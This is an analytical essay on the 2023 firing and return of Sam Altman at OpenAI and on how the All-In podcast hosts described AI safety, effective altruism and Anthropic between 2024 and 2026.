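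This testimony calls for caution because Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. All-In Predictions adds that Sutskever's memo relied heavily on information from Murati, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent witnesses. Still, Sutskever had publicly apologised for his part in the firing and Murati had wanted the old board replaced, so neither had an obvious reason to defend the directors' decision. Their complaints also match Toner's fairly closely.

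### The evidence for an ideological motive

There is still a case for Khosla's explanation, even after WilmerHale's review. Altman tried to remove Toner from the board after her paper criticising OpenAI came out in October 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. When executives warned during the crisis that the firing could destroy OpenAI, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic. A hostile observer could see this as a safety faction trying to stop a company it disapproved of.

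The paper is weaker evidence than it looks. Toner said the dispute over it arose in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman. She said the important issue was that he lied to other directors to push her out. The Wall Street Journal gave a milder version, in which the directors concluded that Altman had left one of them with a misleading impression that another wanted Toner gone. No outsider has seen the directors' notes, so it remains uncertain how serious this was. But in both versions the directors objected to his conduct towards the board, and Toner's views on AI would not explain why the other three cared about it.

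Toner's remark about destroying the company is close to a statement of her legal duty to put the mission before investors' money, though it sounds extreme. She made it after the firing, so it is poor evidence of why she voted to fire Altman. Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors' agreement to restore Altman showed that they wanted to keep the company. I'm not sure it does, because the staff were by then ready to continue the same work at Microsoft, and even a board that wanted to slow AI down would have gained little by refusing to restore him.

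The evidence about the Anthropic talks is less clear. Sutskever recalled that other directors had supported a merger, but Toner publicly disputed this and said she hadn't arranged the call with Anthropic. Either way, the talks came after the firing, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company.

Safety also affected the decision, though less directly. Sutskever considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. A director who thinks a company may build something very dangerous will worry more about a chief executive who can't be trusted, and Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism probably made them more alert to that danger. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, since a director can distrust the chief executive without objecting to any particular product. But Sutskever raised the alarm, and blaming effective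 altruists for the firing ignores his vote, D'Angelo's vote, and most of the documented complaints.

### How the claims of episode 155 turned out

Sacks's claim that Q* triggered the firing was wrong. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner called the Reuters story "totally false". She said the board knew about the research but never received a letter about a breakthrough and didn't act on one. She had stayed silent earlier because the work was confidential, and could speak more freely after OpenAI released its reasoning models o1 and o3. Toner is an interested party, but Platformer had reported in November 2023 that the board received no such letter, and WilmerHale's findings are also consistent with her account. Sacks was more accurate about the technology, because the research he considered important led to o1 and o3.

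Sacks's claim that there was no "smoking gun" has held up only in a narrow sense. No single published document proves a decisive lie to the board, and Toner says that no one incident caused the firing. Sacks used the lack of such proof to suggest that the board had no good cause, but the directors had a long memo, complaints from senior executives and their own experience of Altman. A case built from many small incidents is harder to explain to the public than one dramatic offence, which may be part of why the board explained it so badly.

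Palihapitiya was right about the tender offer, which closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg and Boston Globe reports that All-In Predictions cites. Employees who had feared for the value of their shares gained a lot from Altman's return, since Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion by May 2026. Palihapitiya and Friedberg were also right that more of the backstory would come out, although this was easy to predict with so many unhappy insiders.

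Sacks's forecast about Altman's power was mostly right. Altman rejoined the board within four months, the company restructured broadly as he wanted, and he was still chief executive when he testified in May 2026. But "total control" overstates his power, because state attorneys general reviewed the restructuring and the nonprofit kept formal control of the business, including the power to replace its directors. It is hard to tell how much that power matters in practice, since Altman sits on the nonprofit's board and no board is known to have tried to remove him again.

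The prediction of a lawsuit over the board's power to declare AGI came partly true. Musk's complaint of March 2024 alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, which would have made the board's decision crucial. All-In Predictions scores the prediction as right in substance, but that seems generous. Palihapitiya had expected the financial liability to centre on the directors, but when Musk's case reached trial two years later, it was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and Toner and McCauley appeared as witnesses.

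## How the hosts described AI safety and effective altruism, 2024 to 2026

No host mentioned effective altruism when discussing OpenAI in episode 155. Over the next eighteen months, the hosts talked about OpenAI mostly in terms of money and legal structure. In May 2025, they devoted a long segment to effective altruism. By then Sacks was working for the White House, and the hosts' main target was Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors had approached about a possible merger.

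### Lawsuits, start-ups and a California bill in 2024

When Musk sued OpenAI, the hosts spent about 36 minutes on the case. The All-In (2024) notes for the 8 March episode list a complex structure, tax issues, damages and past comparables, followed by different definitions of AGI. Palihapitiya had raised most of these subjects in episode 155. The listed topics don't include the directors who had invoked OpenAI's charitable mission, although a suit about that mission was a natural occasion to attack them.

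Episode 185, in June 2024, paired OpenAI's for-profit plans with "safety-focused AI startups". That month Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in May, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Founders could now raise venture capital for safety work, which makes it harder to describe safety as a cause for people with no interest in profit.

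California's bill SB 1047 gave critics of effective altruism much better material than the firing had. Nusca (2024), in *Disorder*, described the bill as an attempt to hold developers of large AI models accountable for harm to public safety. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. The husband of McCauley, a member of OpenAI's old board, also supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous sources among the supporters.

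Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Two days later, Calacanis discussed the veto on his other show, This Week in Startups, in *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024). The topics listed for that discussion are the bill's impact, California regulation more broadly, open-source AI and industry leaders' reactions. They don't include effective altruism or the board crisis.

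### The episode of 31 May 2025

In *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, the All-In hosts responded to an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of mass job losses. They spent about 24 minutes on what the episode's notes call the "AI Doomer Ecosystem" before moving on to jobs. Donald Trump had chosen Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, so Sacks was attacking critics of his own policies while serving as an official.

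Sacks began by granting that AI carries real risks. His complaint was that Anthropic kept picking the most sensational version of each one, and he thought there was an agenda behind it. He then described a network with three centres:

- The first was the effective altruism movement. Sacks said that Dustin Moskovitz paid for it through Open Philanthropy, which fed many organisations that were "almost different fronts" for one ideology.
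- The second was Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, one of Anthropic's founders.
- The third was the Biden administration. Two of its AI officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had gone to work for Anthropic.

Sacks said the network's goal was global compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs. The idea appeals to regulators because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, and chips are much easier to count and withhold than software. Sacks listed four elements that he said a quick search would turn up: control of computing resources, safety regulation, international agreements, and social and ethical policy. He matched these to Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Safety Institute, the international summits,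 and the "diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world.

Friedberg's explanation was more general and didn't depend on a network. He said that any big social change leaves a vacuum, and people who think they are smarter or more moral than everyone else rush to fill it. In his account, fear is a good way for them to get power. This motive is reasonable to watch for, but it doesn't show whether a warning is false, since people who want power may also be right about a danger. The explanation also applies to anyone with a plan for AI, including investors and White House advisers.

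Palihapitiya attributed Anthropic's safety warnings to its need to raise money. He said the warnings tended to coincide with important moments in the company's fundraising, and that anyone who asked a language model about this would find it "relatively accurate". He argued that Meta and Google could pay for AI out of their own profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed an angle to attract investors. He called the approach smart and praised Anthropic's product, Claude.

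Calacanis tried to combine the three explanations, saying that companies with an economic interest were using "useful idiots" and people with "god complexes" to become one of the few winners and to get their candidates elected. He included effective altruists among the deluded, though he conceded that they might be the smartest people in the room. Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers who profited from the alcohol bans that preachers demanded.

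The hosts disagreed about whether the warnings were sincere. Palihapitiya asked whether Anthropic's people believed in catastrophe only when they were raising money. Sacks answered, "I think they believe it all the time", and suggested that only the press releases might be timed.

Sacks also said that the risk of a superintelligence escaping human control was above zero, that he thought about it all the time, and that people should be concerned. But he put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and existential risk at a much lower figure, so he thought it reckless to hobble American companies to eliminate existential risk entirely. This comparison omits how much a particular rule would change either risk. A requirement to test models before release might reduce the United States' lead very little, while a ban on large training runs could reduce it a lot. The severity of each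 outcome also matters, because human extinction is permanent and a Chinese lead might not be.

Sacks worried most about government using AI to control people. He had earlier disputed the arguments of the people behind the ideology, but now he wanted them out of Washington. He ended the segment by saying that they hated Trump and needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who had lobbied Trump that spring to dismiss officials she considered disloyal.

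### How well the network claim holds up

The $1.6 billion figure that Calacanis quoted came from an article in *AI Panic*, a newsletter by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and longstanding critic of warnings about AI doom. The figure is her tally of funding for the whole field. Its order of magnitude is plausible, since Open Philanthropy alone had given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. Calacanis said the money had backed groups in order to "scare the bejesus out of everybody" with YouTube and TikTok videos, but much of the field's funding has gone to technical research, university centres and fellowships. For scale, Anthropic raised more than twice the $1.6 billion in a single round in March 2025.

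Most of the personal ties are real. Sacks was out of date in saying that Karnofsky "doles out all the money", because Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy and by early 2025 was working at Anthropic, which is a closer tie than the one Sacks described. Sacks also left out two of the strongest financial links. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's FTX had put about $500 million into it.

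Politico's reporting in 2023 was better evidence of influence over Biden's policies than two officials' later jobs. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the executive order. A reader could reasonably conclude that one donor had unusual influence on a new area of policy. But Open Philanthropy published its grants, and people who share a view and a funder are not necessarily following a common plan.

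Sacks's claim of rebranding is weaker. He said that former Biden officials were posing as "China hawks" because Trump's Washington had no interest in worries about AI safety. But Chhabra had helped lead a large project on China's global role at the Brookings Institution before he joined the Biden administration, so his interest in China came first. Restricting chip exports also has a military rationale that many people with no connection to effective altruism accept.

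Sacks's account of "woke AI" ran two different groups together. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, including a black George Washington, and Google had to suspend the feature. This was an embarrassing failure, but Google was not part of the network that Sacks had just described, and the error came from a clumsy attempt at diversity. People who work on bias in AI and people who work on extinction risk have often been rivals for attention. Biden's order did tell agencies to guard against discrimination. It didn't require companies to put progressive values into their models, and it contained a section on promoting competition, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to anoint two or three winners. (The venture investor Marc Andreessen had said in late 2024 that Biden officials told him in private that only a few companies would be allowed to survive, and this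 may be where the idea came from.)

Some of what Sacks said about Anthropic's warnings was also inaccurate. He criticised a prediction that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, but Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Sacks also said that an alarming sample of Claude's output about bioweapons, later discredited, had led to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. But the British government announced the summit in June 2023, and Anthropic published its main account of testing models for biological risks that July. Amodei had met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May, so he may still have had some influence.

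Palihapitiya's charge about fundraising is hard to test because Anthropic raised money so often. It announced large investments in May and September 2023, March and November 2024, and March 2025, so almost any warning would have fallen within a few months of one. To establish a pattern, Palihapitiya would need to show that warnings came before deals more often than chance would predict. Amodei may well profit from his reputation for caution, but his concern predates the company. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while at Google and five years before Anthropic existed.

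Palihapitiya's advice that people shouldn't yet fear what he called an "exceptionally good autocomplete" has aged worse. It was odd even at the time, because Friedberg had already said in the same conversation that AI would let one software engineer do the work of twenty or fifty.

Those accused rejected this description. Daniela Amodei had told Wired two months earlier that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism, although the company's early investors and her husband had ties to the movement. In July 2025 her brother told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that being called a doomer made him very angry. He said his father had died of a disease that became far more treatable a few years later, so he understood what was lost when technology moved slowly. Neither of them addressed the network itself in these replies, but he did answer the suggestion that Anthropic's leaders simply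 want to stop AI.

### From doomers to regulatory capture

In August 2025, Sacks turned from doomers' motives to their predictions, writing on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had expected one company's model to improve itself rapidly and leave all the others behind. Instead, several companies' models were performing at about the same level. He had a point against forecasts of a single runaway winner, but a few months of close competition couldn't rule out a later acceleration. The main worries about AI also don't depend on one company winning. Competing companies could each build a system they can't control, and competition might leave them less time to check whether they can control it.

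At the end of September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. Four days after the signing, the hosts turned to state laws in *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, an episode whose full title ends with "State AI Regulation Frenzy". Calacanis opened by saying that Sacks would be calling in because he was negotiating on behalf of the United States.

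Sacks used the same word, "frenzy", on X eleven days later, in reply to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for state laws that were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve one's own interests, usually by imposing costs that only large companies can bear.

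SB 53 is a poor example of that. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so they fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors. Amodei made this point in a public statement a week later. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company would prefer one federal standard, and that it had praised much of Trump's plan for AI. Sacks could still argue that fifty different state laws would burden everyone, or that thresholds tend to fall over time. Those are serious objections to state regulation, but neither depends on Anthropic acting in bad faith.

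The hosts kept returning to the company, and in June 2026 they discussed its Fable model in more than one episode.

### Did the 2023 crisis shape the rhetoric?

The board crisis may have influenced how the hosts described AI safety. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* argued in May 2024 that Altman's firing had led many people to disparage AI safety work, because they wrongly believed it was the reason he was fired. OpenAI had by then disbanded the team it set up to control superintelligent systems, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Investors who talked to one another all day could easily have picked up the same view of safety work. But Platformer was describing the industry and didn't trace this view to All-In.

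The hosts themselves didn't make the connection in May 2025. In those 24 minutes Sacks named Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Bankman-Fried, two Biden officials and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, who had just joined Anthropic's board. Nobody mentioned OpenAI's board, Toner or McCauley. Toner would have been a good example for Sacks because she had once worked for Open Philanthropy. If he had considered the crisis an effective altruist coup, he would probably have said so here. The words "EA Cult Returns" in the title suggest that the hosts felt they had dealt with the movement before, but the only earlier scandal they alluded to was FTX, through Bankman-Fried.

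The arguments also predated the crisis. Andreessen had called AI risk a cult and used the "bootleggers and Baptists" comparison in a June 2023 essay, and Politico first reported on Open Philanthropy's fellows a month before the board fired Altman. Sacks could have made nearly all the same arguments in 2025 if Altman had kept his job.

Sacks's new office explains the timing much better. He told listeners he was raising the subject because he had just returned from arranging AI partnerships with Gulf states, and some of the people attacking those deals as a gift to China had written the Biden policy he was replacing. The episode's notes also link to a Semafor article, published the day before, about Anthropic's opposition to a part of Trump's budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Sacks argued mainly from competition with China and used Biden's order and Gemini's pictures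 as examples. FTX gave him a disgraced name to attach to the movement, but it had collapsed two and a half years earlier, so it can't explain the timing.

The hosts' suspicion of people who say they aren't motivated by money carried over from 2023. In episode 155, Sacks argued that directors without a profit motive would follow political agendas, and in 2025 he, Friedberg and Calacanis all described safety advocates as people seeking power or sure of their own superiority. These views are similar, but a libertarian-leaning investor could hold them regardless of what happened at OpenAI. Sacks also objected to Hastings's politics but said nothing about the Anthropic trust that had appointed him. The trust's members hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors, which made it the nearest thing in the industry to the arrangement Sacks had condemned at OpenAI.

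Palihapitiya's argument changed more. In 2023 he thought OpenAI's employees had backed Altman because a sale of their shares was at stake. In 2025 he said Anthropic's employees were also selling shares in its funding rounds, and that getting rich would "cement" their worldview and lead them to spread it more aggressively. He applied the same idea about money to the opposite side. If he was right both times, the profit motive strengthens whatever a company's staff already want to do, which counts against Sacks's view that it keeps ideology in check.
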